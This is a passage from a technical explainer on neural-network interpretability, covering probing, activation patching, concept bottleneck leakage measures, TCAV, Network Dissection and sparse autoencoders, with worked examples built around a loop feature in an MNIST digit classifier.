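Suppose the 8 has activations (2, 1) and the 3 has (1, −2). With the same probe direction as before, $\hat w=(0.6,0.8)$, their loop components are 2 and −1. The patch adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) to the 3's activations, giving (2.8, 0.4). This raises the loop component to 2 and leaves the component along (4, −3) unchanged. The researcher then runs the remaining layers and compares the score for 8 minus the score for 3 before and after the patch. TCAV, the test for which Kim and colleagues developed concept activation vectors, estimates the effect of a very small step along such a direction, whereas patching takes a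 full step and measures the result.

If the difference moves toward 8, the patched component is enough to influence the answer in that image. Removal tests whether the network needs the component. A feature with two copies can pass the patching test and fail the removal test. A feature can also fail the patching test and pass the removal test if the network combines loops with other evidence, since a loop signal alone is then not enough to make a 3 look like an 8. A patch with no effect may also mean that later attention layers overwrote it. In Sanghavi's experiments with distance, patches in early layers lost over 95% of their effect on later probes within two layers, while patches in middle layers kept 76% after one layer.

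Even a clear shift toward 8 would not settle whether the direction represents loops. The patch copies a single number, so a 0 with a loop component of 2 would have the same effect on the 3 as the 8 did. The researcher therefore has to look at all ten scores. A direction that represented "8" would mainly raise the score for 8, while one that represented loops should raise the scores for 0, 6, 8 and 9. But patching between digits has the same weakness as probing across digits, because if the activations form ten clusters, a direction for any arbitrary group of four digits could raise the scores for those four.

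### Mismatches between probing and patching in a counting network

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared the two kinds of evidence in a vision transformer. They fine-tuned ViT-B/32 to count one to ten black shapes until it made no errors, then copied whole tokens between images with different counts. They also trained linear probes to predict the count from the same kinds of token.

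Probes could read the count from the class token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but replacing that token changed the answer only in the final layers. Before then, attention was probably still adding information from the patches. For tokens from patches with objects, probes read the count poorly in the middle layers, but copying one of these tokens there could change the answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probe accuracy on these tokens exceeded 90%, but copying them had no effect. Choosing a layer by probe score would have picked the wrong layer to intervene on for both kinds of token.

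Huang and Chang checked 20 pairs of images on one trained network. They also replaced entire tokens, so the middle-layer effect may come from information other than the count. In one test, copying a token from an image with four objects into an image with one object changed the answer to 2, never to 4. This would be consistent with the token carrying partial evidence about nearby objects rather than the total.

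### Probe scores and the tokens that matter

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, compared linear probes with a readout that needs no training. The readout multiplies any token at any layer by the network's final classification matrix, which gives a score for every class. They trained the probes on ten images per class for every token position and layer of a ViT-B/32.

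To test whether a ranking identifies the tokens that matter, they removed tokens step by step in ranked order and measured the network's classification accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall slowly when the lowest-ranked tokens are removed first and quickly when the highest-ranked are removed first. With a ranking based on the readout, the area under the accuracy curve was 83.6% when they removed the lowest-ranked tokens first and 41.3% when they removed the highest-ranked first. The probes decoded the class more accurately than the readout did in some inner layers, but their scores did not significantly predict which tokens mattered.

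The comparison was slightly uneven because the readout ranking used gradients to estimate how much each token would help the class token if it received more attention, while the probe ranking used only how well the class could be decoded. Gradients already measure influence, so part of the readout ranking's advantage may come from the gradients rather than the readout.

Although the classification matrix has no row for loops, multiplying it by the loop direction quickly shows how the direction would change each of the ten digit scores if no further layers intervened. If all ten changes are nearly equal for a direction from the last layer's attention output, the direction has little direct effect on the answer, though it could still affect the answer through the last feedforward step.

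### Encoded but unused evidence in vision-language models

A network can also leave information unused on particular images. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the color, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 photographs. For each wrong answer, they used probes to check whether the model's image tokens contained evidence of the object and its correct attribute. The probes detected this evidence with an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

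They estimate that the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because a probe can be fooled, they also derive a lower bound,

$$1-\frac{P(\text{probe finds no evidence}\mid\text{error})}{P(\text{probe finds no evidence after obscuring the object}\mid\text{error})},$$

where obscuring means, for example, blurring the object. A probe that often reports evidence in obscured images makes the denominator smaller and the bound lower. If it finds no evidence in 15.6% of errors normally and 69% after obscuring, the bound is about 77%. The published bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. They assume that the probe misses evidence in obscured images no more often than in images whose evidence the model really lacks.

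Even when the model answers wrongly, the evidence may have raised the correct answer's score, but not enough to change the answer. Veikherman and colleagues therefore also intervened by increasing the model's attention to the object. This corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it had not. So the probe predicted where better use of the image would help, which its accuracy alone could not show.

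### Changing a few attention heads

Intervening on individual attention heads can show which ones carry a feature to the output. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, represent each ImageNet class by its row in the classification matrix. They measure the cosine similarity between that row and what each head adds to the class token, averaged over 200 images of the class, and select the three highest-scoring heads. They then multiply the output of those heads by a number $s$ between −1 and 1.

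In a ViT-B/32, which has 144 heads, this lowered accuracy on the chosen class to 0%, while the network mostly kept its accuracy on the other classes. Su and colleagues suspect that it also lost some of its ability to recognize similar classes. Negative values of $s$ reverse a head's contribution instead of removing it, so only the results at $s=0$ are comparable to removal. The method also starts from the class row, the direction that determines the class score, so it is likely to find heads that affect that score. For loops, the probe's direction would have to replace the class row, and a link to the output would then be more informative because the method would not start from the class score. Changing three heads would be a much less selective intervention in a network with only 16.

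In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) instead found heads by their effect on the answer. They made 100 pairs of images with different numbers of black dots in otherwise matching layouts, and copied the output of one head at a time between the images in a pair in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Copying changed the difference between the scores of the two answers by more than 0.05 for 43 of the 784 heads, or 5.5%. When they copied whole groups of tokens, they found that the image tokens determined the answer before layer 15, and that this influence passed to the last token of the prompt over layers 15–22.

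Che and colleagues warn that a linear probe can reach over 99% accuracy at counting in such simple images before the language model has processed them. MNIST digits are just as simple, so a high probe score for loops is also weak evidence about any particular head. Testing heads one at a time can miss an important head, because a backup head may take over when it is removed.

### A test for loops in the digit classifier

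The most convincing test would change the loop and keep the digit fixed. It would compare images of open 4s with copies in which a few pixels of ink close the top. Let $D$ be the classifier's score for 9 minus its score for 4. If closing the top does not change $D$, the classifier does not rely on that loop to separate 4s from 9s, even if a probe can detect it accurately.

If $D$ does rise, the next step is to find out how much of the change passes through the loop component of the attention output. The researcher fits the direction on other 4s, open against closed, so that digit identity cannot supply it. This follows a refinement by Ravfogel and colleagues, who trained each probe on examples from a single class. The researcher then runs the open 4, copies in only the loop component from its closed version at the class token, and computes

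$$\text{share}=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{open}}}{D_{\text{closed}}-D_{\text{open}}}.$$

Suppose $D$ is −6 for the open 4 and 2 for the closed one. If patching the loop component from the closed version into the open one raises $D$ to −2, that component accounts for half of the effect. Patching one layer at a time shows where the effect arises, and patching all four together prevents later layers from undoing it. The opposite patch, from the open version into the closed one, should lower $D$. If it does not, the network probably has another copy of the information.

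Three comparisons are needed. The first patches along random directions with steps of the same size, to test whether any change that large disrupts the classifier. The second uses another set of edited 4s, with the same amount of ink added where it closes no loop, to test whether the direction responds to ink. The third applies the direction learned from 4s to other digits, to test whether it means "resembles a 9". A loop direction should move 3s toward 8 and 5s toward 6, while a direction for 9 would move them all toward 9. Moving 3s toward 8 and 5s toward 6 would be strong evidence that the classifier relies on a general loop feature. If this doesn't happen, the classifier could still use separate features for upper and lower loops.

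Intensity is a better candidate for information that is encoded but unused. In the recipe's images, brightness is independent of the digit, so it cannot help the classifier directly. It might still help indirectly, because whether a gray pixel in a gap belongs to the stroke depends on how bright the ink is. Swapping the intensity component between a bright and a dim copy of the same digit would test this. If the scores change mainly for digits with nearly closed gaps, the network uses intensity to interpret the strokes.

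## What changes when the network is trained to predict the feature?

The probes so far left the network frozen. If the probe's gradient also reaches the network, a good score answers a different question. The usual method trains both together on a joint loss,

$$L=L_{\text{digit}}+\lambda L_{\text{loop}},$$

where $L_{\text{digit}}$ is the cross-entropy loss for the ten digits, $L_{\text{loop}}$ is the same kind of loss for the loop label, and $\lambda$ sets how much loops count. With a linear predictor $\hat p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$ on the attention output $h$, the loop term sends this gradient back into the network:

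$$\lambda\frac{\partial L_{\text{loop}}}{\partial h}=\lambda(\hat p-y)\,w .$$

Suppose an image has a loop ($y=1$) and the predictor gives it a probability of 0.3. The gradient is $-0.7\lambda w$, so training pushes the activations for that image along $w$. It pushes the activations for images without a loop the other way. Over many steps the two groups can separate along $w$ even if the network had no loop direction before training.

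If the trained network predicts loops in digits by new writers, a transformer of this size can learn to compute loops and encode them in its attention outputs while classifying digits. The hand-built loop counter described earlier showed only that suitable weights exist. But this result isn't evidence of what the network would learn from digit labels alone, because the extra loss trained it to predict loops. To measure the effect of that loss, a researcher can train two copies from the same starting weights, one with the loss and one without it ($\lambda=0$), and fit frozen probes to both.

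The tests within a single digit are still necessary after joint training, because a network can reduce the loop loss just by identifying the digit. A low score is also ambiguous, since $\lambda$ may be too small or the training set too limited.

### Attention over named concepts

Some designs build the named features into the attention layer. The ConceptTransformer, which Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Attention-based Interpretability with Concept Transformers*, replaces the final classification step of an image network. It learns one vector for each concept, such as "black wings". The image patches supply the queries, and the concept vectors supply the keys and values, so the attention weight $\alpha_{pc}$ is the share with which patch $p$ draws on concept $c$. The score of class $i$ is

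$$s_i=\sum_c\gamma_c\,\beta_{ci},\qquad \gamma_c=\frac1P\sum_{p=1}^{P}\alpha_{pc},$$

where $P$ is the number of patches and $\beta_{ci}$ is a learned number for how strongly concept $c$ supports class $i$. Human annotations specify which concepts each patch should attend to. If $A$ is the table of actual attention weights and $H$ the table of desired ones, the training loss is

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\lVert A-H\rVert_F^2 ,$$

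which adds up the squared differences between the two tables.

The value vectors here are the same for every image, unlike in ordinary attention, so the attention output depends on the image only through the weights. Rigotti and colleagues prove that setting $\gamma_c$ to zero always lowers the probability of the class that concept $c$ supports most. This guarantee covers how the weight affects the answer, but not whether the weight named "loop" responds to loops, which depends on how well the network learned from the annotations.

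The weights also have to sum to one, so a larger weight on one concept leaves less for the others. For a 0, the network can put all its attention on "loop", but for a 9 that also shows a straight stem, it has to divide its attention between "loop" and "stem". The weight therefore measures the loop's share of the evidence, and a low value does not always mean that the loop is absent.

Rigotti and colleagues tested the module on MNIST with the ten digits as concepts and "even or odd" as the task. With 7,000 training images, accuracy was 99% whether or not they supervised the attention. With 100 to 500 images, supervision raised it by about 5%. They also varied $\lambda$ on a collection of 14,350 everyday objects with labeled attributes such as "wheel" and "furry":

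| $\lambda$ | Error in concept attention | Class loss | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.148 | 61.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.115 | 0.153 | 60.1% |
| 1 | 0.086 | 0.153 | 61.3% |
| 2 | 0.074 | 0.160 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 0.060 | 0.173 | 61.2% |

Supervision cut the concept error by three quarters, so the network could evidently learn the attributes. Accuracy barely changed, although the class loss rose. Without the extra loss, nothing ties a particular concept vector to the word "wheel", so the high error at $\lambda=0$ doesn't show that the unsupervised network failed to learn the attributes. Finding out whether it represented wheels in some other way would require probing that network.

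On CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, accuracy was 88.0% with concept labels and 76.9% without them, according to the results table, although the text puts the gain at 8.2%. Hong, Park and Pavlic (2023) ran the same comparison in *Concept-Centric Transformers* and got 86.4% and 75.4%, which supports the table's larger gap.

Hong and colleagues replaced the fixed concept vectors with slots that the network computes separately for each image. Each patch divides its attention among the slots, so the slots compete for patches. The network then updates each slot using an average of the patches, weighted by this attention, and repeats the process. Afterward, the patches attend to the final slots, as they attend to concept vectors in the ConceptTransformer. An optional sparsity loss encourages attention to concentrate on a few slots.

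Their test on CIFAR-100 used 100 kinds of object as concepts and 20 broader groups as classes. The new model chose the right group for 93.0% of the images and put the most attention on the right concept for 83.4%. The ConceptTransformer reached 92.1% and 73.3%, so for at least 18.8% of the images it chose the right group but put the most attention on the wrong concept. In one example, it correctly chose "people" for a picture of a boy but put the most attention on "baby".

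However, the slots weaken the link between the weights and the answer. Since their values depend on the image, the same attention to a "loop" slot could support a 6 in one image and a 9 in another. This may be why concept labels hardly affected the model's accuracy on birds (91.2% with them and 90.9% without). Without labels, the slots also have no names, so people have to guess their meaning from examples.

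*ASCENT-ViT* (Sinha, Xiong and Zhang, 2025), a later design, supervises attention with maps of where each concept appears. It adds image features at three scales to the patch tokens before matching them to concepts. On bird images, it found 87.2% of the annotated concept pixels, compared with 83.6% for a ConceptTransformer-style module on the same network. Another of its datasets, MNIST with added labels for curved and straight lines, is close to the loop example. There, *ASCENT-ViT* classified 95.8% of the digits correctly, the older module 95.7%, and a plain vision transformer 93.8%. The concept labels may not account for the whole two-point gain over the plain transformer, which also lacked the extra attention module.

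### Forcing the decision through the feature

A concept bottleneck model predicts named features from the image and then predicts the class from those features alone. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. In the digit example, the transformer would output a score for each feature, and a small classifier (the head) would receive only these scores. If the head is linear, its weights show how much each feature contributes to the answer.

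There are three common ways to train such a model. Independent training trains the feature predictor on the feature labels and the head with the true feature values as input. Sequential training trains the feature predictor first, then trains the head on its predictions. Joint training trains both at once on a weighted sum of the feature loss and the class loss, so the class loss also affects the feature scores.

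A bottleneck with loops as its only feature would be very narrow. A head that received only "loop" or "no loop" could predict at most two digits. If every 0, 6, 8 and 9 had a loop and no other digit did, its best choice would be 9 for images with a loop and 1 for the rest, which would be right for 21% of the MNIST training images. Counting the loops would raise the maximum accuracy to 31%, because the head could then also recognize an 8. A useful digit bottleneck therefore needs many more features, such as the position of each loop and the number of stroke ends.

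Some recent models avoid this limit by giving the head other features as well as the concepts. *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) joins the concept scores to the ordinary features of a vision transformer, because concept scores alone lower accuracy. As a result, the class decision does not have to depend on the concepts.

### How a loop score can carry the digit

A bottleneck can also fail without such a bypass, because a score between 0 and 1 can encode more than a yes or no. Concept leakage occurs when a unit trained to predict a named feature also carries extra information about the class. Here that information in the loop score helps the head predict the digit, whereas in the label leakage described earlier, a probe used the digit to predict the loop.

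A model might have to tell 6s from 9s using only a loop score $s$, when every image contains a closed loop. The true loop label is 1 for both digits, so it cannot separate them. But joint training could give every 6 a score of 0.99 and every 9 a score of 0.91, and the classification head could compute the log-odds of a 9 as $100\,(0.95-s)$. This is −4 for a 6 and 4 for a 9, so the head is right every time with 98% confidence. The loop predictor also looks perfect, because both scores are well above 0.5.

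The joint loss favors this solution. These illustrative losses assume equal numbers of 6s and 9s:

| Score for 6s | Score for 9s | Loop loss | Digit loss | Total with $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.693 | 0.703 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.052 | 0.018 | 0.070 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.033 |

Lowering the score for 9s to 0.91 raises the loop loss by 0.042 and lowers the digit loss by 0.675, so it reduces the total loss unless $\lambda$ is above 16. In the last row, the head uses a weight of 800 instead of 100 to read a much smaller gap, which reduces the total loss for $\lambda$ up to about 133. A larger $\lambda$ shrinks the gap but does not remove the incentive to create one. Penalizing large weights in the head would help, because the head needs large weights to read small gaps.

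*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) draws on a distinction from information theory between sufficient representations, which keep all the information about a concept, and minimal ones, which keep nothing else. The loop loss rewards sufficiency, but no part of the joint loss rewards minimality.

Leakage also means that an accurate correction to a feature score can make the model's answer wrong. Suppose a person sees that the loop in a 9 is closed and raises the loop's score from 0.91 to 1. The log-odds fall from 4 to −5, and the model changes its answer from "9" to "6", with 99% confidence.

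The simplest remedy is a hard bottleneck, which gives the head 0s and 1s instead of exact scores. In the example, the head would then receive a 1 for both digits. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026), hard bottlenecks were slightly less accurate than soft ones: 38.0% against 39.3% on CIFAR-100 and 67.3% against 67.5% on birds. Independent training also helps, because a head trained only on true 0s and 1s cannot learn what a score of 0.91 means.

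Papers disagree about whether concept bottlenecks leak more with hard or soft concepts. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, credit a 2021 study by Mahinpei and colleagues with the finding that hard concepts leak more. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, cites the same study for leakage through soft scores. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) found that soft concepts leaked more, which favors the second reading. They also found less leakage in models designed for higher concept accuracy, as the example would suggest.

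### Measuring concept leakage

One test is to predict the class from concepts that should be irrelevant to it. Intensity suits the digit network because the median ink intensity of the recipe's images is independent of the digit. If the network outputs both loops and intensity, a researcher can train a classifier to predict the digit from the intensity score alone. The true intensity would give about 11% accuracy, the share of the most common digit, so a clearly higher accuracy means that the score contains information other than intensity. Part of the excess may come from ordinary errors, for example if the network underestimates the brightness of thin strokes and so gives 1s low scores. Comparing the accuracy with that from a network trained only on intensity would show how much the digit loss added.

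Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, extend this test to the whole bottleneck. Their measure, LEAK, ranks the $k$ concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the class, weakest first. For each $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, it trains one linear classifier on the true values of the first $\ell$ concepts and another on the model's scores for them. Let $F_\ell^{\text{true}}$ and $F_\ell^{\text{model}}$ be their F1 scores. Then

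$$\text{LEAK}=\frac{\frac1k\sum_\ell\max\!\left(F_\ell^{\text{model}}-F_\ell^{\text{true}},\,0\right)}{1-\frac1k\sum_\ell F_\ell^{\text{true}}} .$$

The denominator caps LEAK at 1. With three concepts, suppose the true values give 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the model's scores give 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. The gaps are 0.3, 0.2 and 0, and average 0.167. The largest possible average gap is 0.5, so LEAK is 0.167 / 0.5, or 0.33.

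Standard bottleneck models with human concept labels had a LEAK of 0.10 on birds, 0.18 on computer-drawn shapes, and 0.41 on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to predict gender from 39 other attributes. The model for shapes leaked even though it predicted the concepts with an average AUC of 0.99. A low LEAK can also mean that the scores contain little useful information. For example, one model had a LEAK of 0.01 on birds, but its F1 score for predicting the species was 0.27.

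Another measure, concept-to-label leakage (CTL), works on one concept at a time. Alshami and colleagues use the form

$$\text{CTL}_i=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{I(c_i,y)-I(c_i^*,y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $c_i$ is the predicted concept, $c_i^*$ its true value and $y$ the class. It gives the extra information about the class as a share of the total uncertainty. In the example with 6s and 9s, the class has one bit of uncertainty. The true loop label removes none of it and the leaky score removes all of it, so CTL is 1.

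For continuous scores, the information terms must be estimated. In mainly synthetic tests, *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that the estimate's stability depended on the classifier, and that boosted decision trees were the most reliable. CTL can also miss information that only a combination of concepts reveals.

A model can have a low CTL without using its concepts to predict the class. *Measuring What Matters*, a 2026 benchmark study, reports a CTL of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, 0.098 for a model that represents each concept by a vector, and 0.002 for an energy-based model, each from a single training run. The energy-based model's CTL is so low because it predicts the class from the image, not from its concepts.

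Park uses a more drastic test. It shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that each image keeps its class but receives the concepts of a random other image, and then retrains the model. The concepts still occur together as often as before, but they contain no information about the image or the class. If a model's decisions depend on what its concepts mean, its accuracy should fall to chance. These are the results on CIFAR-100, with 892 concepts:

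| Model | Accuracy with shuffled concepts |
|---|---|
| Chance | 1.0% |
| Hard bottleneck | 1.0% |
| Latent class bottleneck | 1.0% |
| Stochastic bottleneck | 5.0% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 65.3% |

The label-free model takes its concept scores from CLIP, a network that measures how well a text matches an image, and passes them on as continuous values. Its accuracy was about 65% both with the real concepts and with concepts whose names meant nothing. Hundreds of continuous scores probably preserve enough of the underlying network's features to identify the class, regardless of the concepts' names. On CIFAR-10, setting 50 of the real model's 143 concepts to their true values lowered its accuracy from 86.7% to 77.8%, as expected from leakage.

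The shuffled test measures how much class information a design can pass through meaningless concepts. The same design may pass a different amount when the concepts are real. A soft loop score would probably fail the test. If 40% of the labels are "loop" and the labels are shuffled, the best prediction is 0.4 for every image. Moving a score by 0.02 to mark the digit would add less than 0.001 to the loop loss, so even a weak digit loss would be enough to encourage it.

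### What people gain from supervised features

People choose the meaning of a supervised feature in advance, so nobody has to work out afterward what a slot or a direction stands for. A person who disagrees with a score can also change it. Sinha and Zhang see this control as the main reason to trust supervised concepts, though they require a label for every image. The label defines what the score should measure, but the model may compute the score from something else. Alshami and colleagues found that models with accurate concepts often based them on the wrong part of the image. The edited digits described earlier can test whether this happens for loops.

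Corrections can be very effective if the bottleneck doesn't leak. Park's latent class model assumes that images fall into hidden groups, each with a typical combination of concepts, and uses a correction to one concept to update the others. Suppose a digit is equally likely to belong to a "round" group, where 90% have a loop and 90% have a curved stroke, or an "angular" group, where 10% have a loop and 20% have a curved stroke. The chance of a curved stroke starts at 55%. If a person confirms a loop, the digit is 90% likely to be in the round group, and the chance of a curved stroke rises to 83%. On birds, five corrections raised this model's accuracy from 72.4% to 96.9%, and a standard hard bottleneck's from 67.3% to 76.8%.

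People also make mistakes, particularly with ambiguous features such as a nearly closed loop. When Park made 20% of the corrections wrong, the latent class model's accuracy on birds, averaged over the whole series of corrections, fell from about 99% to 82%. It recovered to 94% when the model accounted for the error rate and gave less weight to answers that did not fit the others.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete in practice, and a model without leakage cannot be accurate if the named concepts do not determine the class. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training the model to give the right class after people have corrected all the concepts, so that the leaked information cannot override the corrections. Debole and colleagues also leave open whether models should always avoid leakage.

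For digits, this is a reasonable defense of an accurate classifier, since loops alone can identify only about a fifth of the images. It is less useful to a researcher who wants the score to measure only loops. A score that also separates 6s from 9s may not harm the classifier, but a difference between two such scores could reflect either the loop or the digit.

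## How are probes used to check explanation systems?

The units of a bottleneck model are named after the features they were trained on, but the parts of an ordinary network have no names, so researchers use explanation systems to describe them after training. A description might be "this neuron detects loops". Researchers can test it with a probing study. They compute loop labels from the pixels, without using the network or the explanation system, and check how well the neuron's activity matches the labels.

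### Comparing three scores

The test compares three AUCs on the same images. The first comes from ranking the images by the neuron's activation, with no fitting. The second comes from a linear probe on all the activations in the same layer. The third comes from a baseline that uses only the digit, and it was 0.91 with the illustrative rates used earlier. The numbers below are also illustrative.

| Named neuron | Probe on the whole layer | Digit alone | Likely reading |
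|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.91 | The description fits, pending tests within each digit |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.91 | The neuron may only separate groups of digits, while other parts of the layer carry more about loops |
| 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.91 | The description is wrong or too broad, or many neurons share the feature |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | Neither the neuron nor the layer shows linear evidence of loops beyond the digit |
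| 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.91 | Something is wrong with the probe or its training labels |

A neuron's description can be true even when the neuron scores low. A neuron that responds only to loops in the upper half of the image would miss most 6s, which would lower its AUC, but nearly every image that activates it would have a loop. Reporting both precision (the share of activating images that have a loop) and recall (the share of images with a loop that activate the neuron) distinguishes this neuron from one whose description is wrong.

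The pattern in the last row should not occur with enough good data, because the probe could put all its weight on the neuron and match the neuron's performance. If it does occur, the probe may have had too few training examples, or it may have learned systematic errors in its training labels that someone had corrected in the test set.

The neuron's score involves no fitting only if nobody used the loop labels to find the neuron. If a system searched 1,000 neurons for the best match to those labels, the researcher should test the chosen neuron on images that weren't used in the search. The researcher should also repeat the comparison among images of the same digit, where the baseline drops to 0.5.

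### TCAV: testing a direction

TCAV, the test that Kim and colleagues built on concept activation vectors (CAVs), applies to a direction instead of a neuron. Let $g_k(h)$ be the network's score for class $k$ as a function of the activations $h$, and let $v$ be the CAV, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity of the class score to the concept is the directional derivative

$$S_k(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\frac{g_k(h+\epsilon v)-g_k(h)}{\epsilon}=\nabla g_k(h)\cdot v ,$$

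and the TCAV score is the share of images of class $k$ for which $S_k(x)$ is positive.

Suppose the loop direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradients of the score for 8 on three images of an 8 are (1, 0.5), (−1, 1) and (0.5, −1). The sensitivities are 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5. Two of the three are positive, so the TCAV score is 2/3. Only the signs count, so a class can have a TCAV score of 1 even if loops barely affect the model's score for that class.

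The TCAV score is also uninformative in the last layer of the small MNIST transformer. If we ignore the final normalization, each digit score there is a fixed weighted sum of the class token's numbers, so the gradient is the same for every image and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

Because random images also produce a CAV, Kim and colleagues added a significance test. They train the CAV repeatedly, typically 500 times, each time against a different set of random images. They then use a two-sided t-test, with a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses, to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. With so many runs, small differences become significant. If the scores averaged 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error would be 0.013, and the average would be 4.5 standard errors from 0.5.

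All the runs use the same concept images, so accidental properties of those images affect every CAV. A fixed set of random images could therefore also pass the test. Repeating the whole procedure with many random sets in place of the concept images would measure how often this happens.

A significant TCAV score supports the claim that a direction affects the class, but the direction may not represent loops. Applying the three scores to the CAV instead of the named neuron can test this. If the CAV cannot rank closed 4s above open ones, "loops" is the wrong name for the direction, even if its TCAV score is high. The relative CAV, a variant from the same paper, trains the classifier on two chosen sets of examples instead of one chosen set and random images. Using closed 4s and open 4s as the two sets would remove most of the digit's influence.

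### Network Dissection: testing where a unit responds

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) treats each unit of a convolutional network as an attempt to outline a concept in the image. Its dataset, Broden, combines several collections of labeled photographs and covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colors. For most concepts, people have marked which pixels show them.

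For each unit, the method finds the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. It enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the image and keeps the region above the threshold, $M(x)$. It then compares this region with the labeled region $L(x)$ by intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\sum_x|M(x)\cap L(x)|}{\sum_x|M(x)\cup L(x)|}.$$

A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

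On MNIST, a program could mark the background enclosed by each loop, so nobody would have to do it by hand. But the fixed threshold would suit some features better than others. If loop interiors covered 3% of all pixels, a unit active on 0.5% of all pixels could reach an IoU of at most 0.5/3, or about 0.17. If ink covered 19%, as in the earlier example with 150 ink pixels, even a unit that responded only to ink could reach at most about 0.026 and would fail. The intensity of the whole image has no region to outline. *CoSy* (2024), a later study of textual explanations of neurons, lists the need for pixel-level labels as a limit of the method.

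Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units matter. They trained AlexNet, an early image network, to recognize scenes. They then replaced the 256 units in its last convolutional layer with random combinations of those units by rotating the activation space. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, although the rotated activations contained the same information.

A linear probe cannot detect whether a feature is in one unit or spread across several, because the probe can still compute the same weighted sums after a rotation or an invertible output matrix is applied. An explanation system that describes single units therefore needs a good score for the unit itself as well as for the probe.

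Among units that people could interpret consistently, raters accepted 71% of the method's automatic descriptions in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first. They accepted 91% and 82% of the descriptions written by people for the same layers. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in the first layer to Broden's limited selection of simple colors and textures. In another layer, the method labeled a unit "crosswalk" that a person had described as "horizontal lines". Testing the unit on labeled stripes on other objects could show which description fits better.

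### Sparse autoencoders: testing names found afterward

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for features without being given any labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions $d_j$ and approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few of them:

$$h\approx b+\sum_j z_j d_j ,\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\cdot(\text{penalty on active entries}),$$

where $\hat h$ is the approximation. Each number $z_j$ is called a latent, and for a given input most latents are zero. For the 64 numbers of the small transformer's attention output, an SAE might have 512 latents, about eight of them active for each image. A person or a language model then looks at the inputs that activate a latent most strongly and describes what they have in common.

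*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels, so it can be compared directly with ordinary probes. An ordinary probe has an advantage because it learns from the labels and can use every activation. The comparison therefore tests how much of the readable information the SAE captures in latents that people can name.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this question. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a text mentions a living room, mainly on the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 autoencoder latents whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared the results with those of five kinds of ordinary classifier fitted to the model's full activations.

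To imitate a researcher choosing between methods, one study selected the method that did best on validation data for each task and measured its test AUC. Adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered the average test AUC, and didn't meaningfully improve results when training examples were scarce or one answer was rare. In direct comparisons, SAE probes also did worse than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

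The SAEs' apparent performance depended strongly on the baseline. SAE probes on the last token of each text beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2% of the tasks. Taking each latent's highest value over all tokens raised this to 19.6% on a subset of 60 tasks. The share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also used all tokens, through learned attention weights.

Single latents in the same study show how a name and a score can disagree:

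- One latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The latent was useful and the name was wrong.
- The latent for "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 after translation into French. It tracked an English phrase more than the idea of a living room.
- A latent that responded mainly to punctuation separated AI-written from human-written texts with an AUC of 0.82. The AI texts in the dataset more often ended with a period, and the human ones with a space.

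A fourth latent, which responded to ungrammatical sentences, outperformed the ordinary probe. Many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels were in fact ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the vote differed from 25% of the labels. On those examples, the single latent matched the vote more often than logistic regression trained on the original labels did. The SAE was trained without those labels, so it could not learn their errors. If a loop-counting program regularly mislabeled 6s with faint joins, a latent could likewise be right where a probe trained on the program's labels was wrong. However, logistic regression also helped find the errors in the grammar labels, so the SAE was not needed to notice them.

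### AxBench and the importance of names

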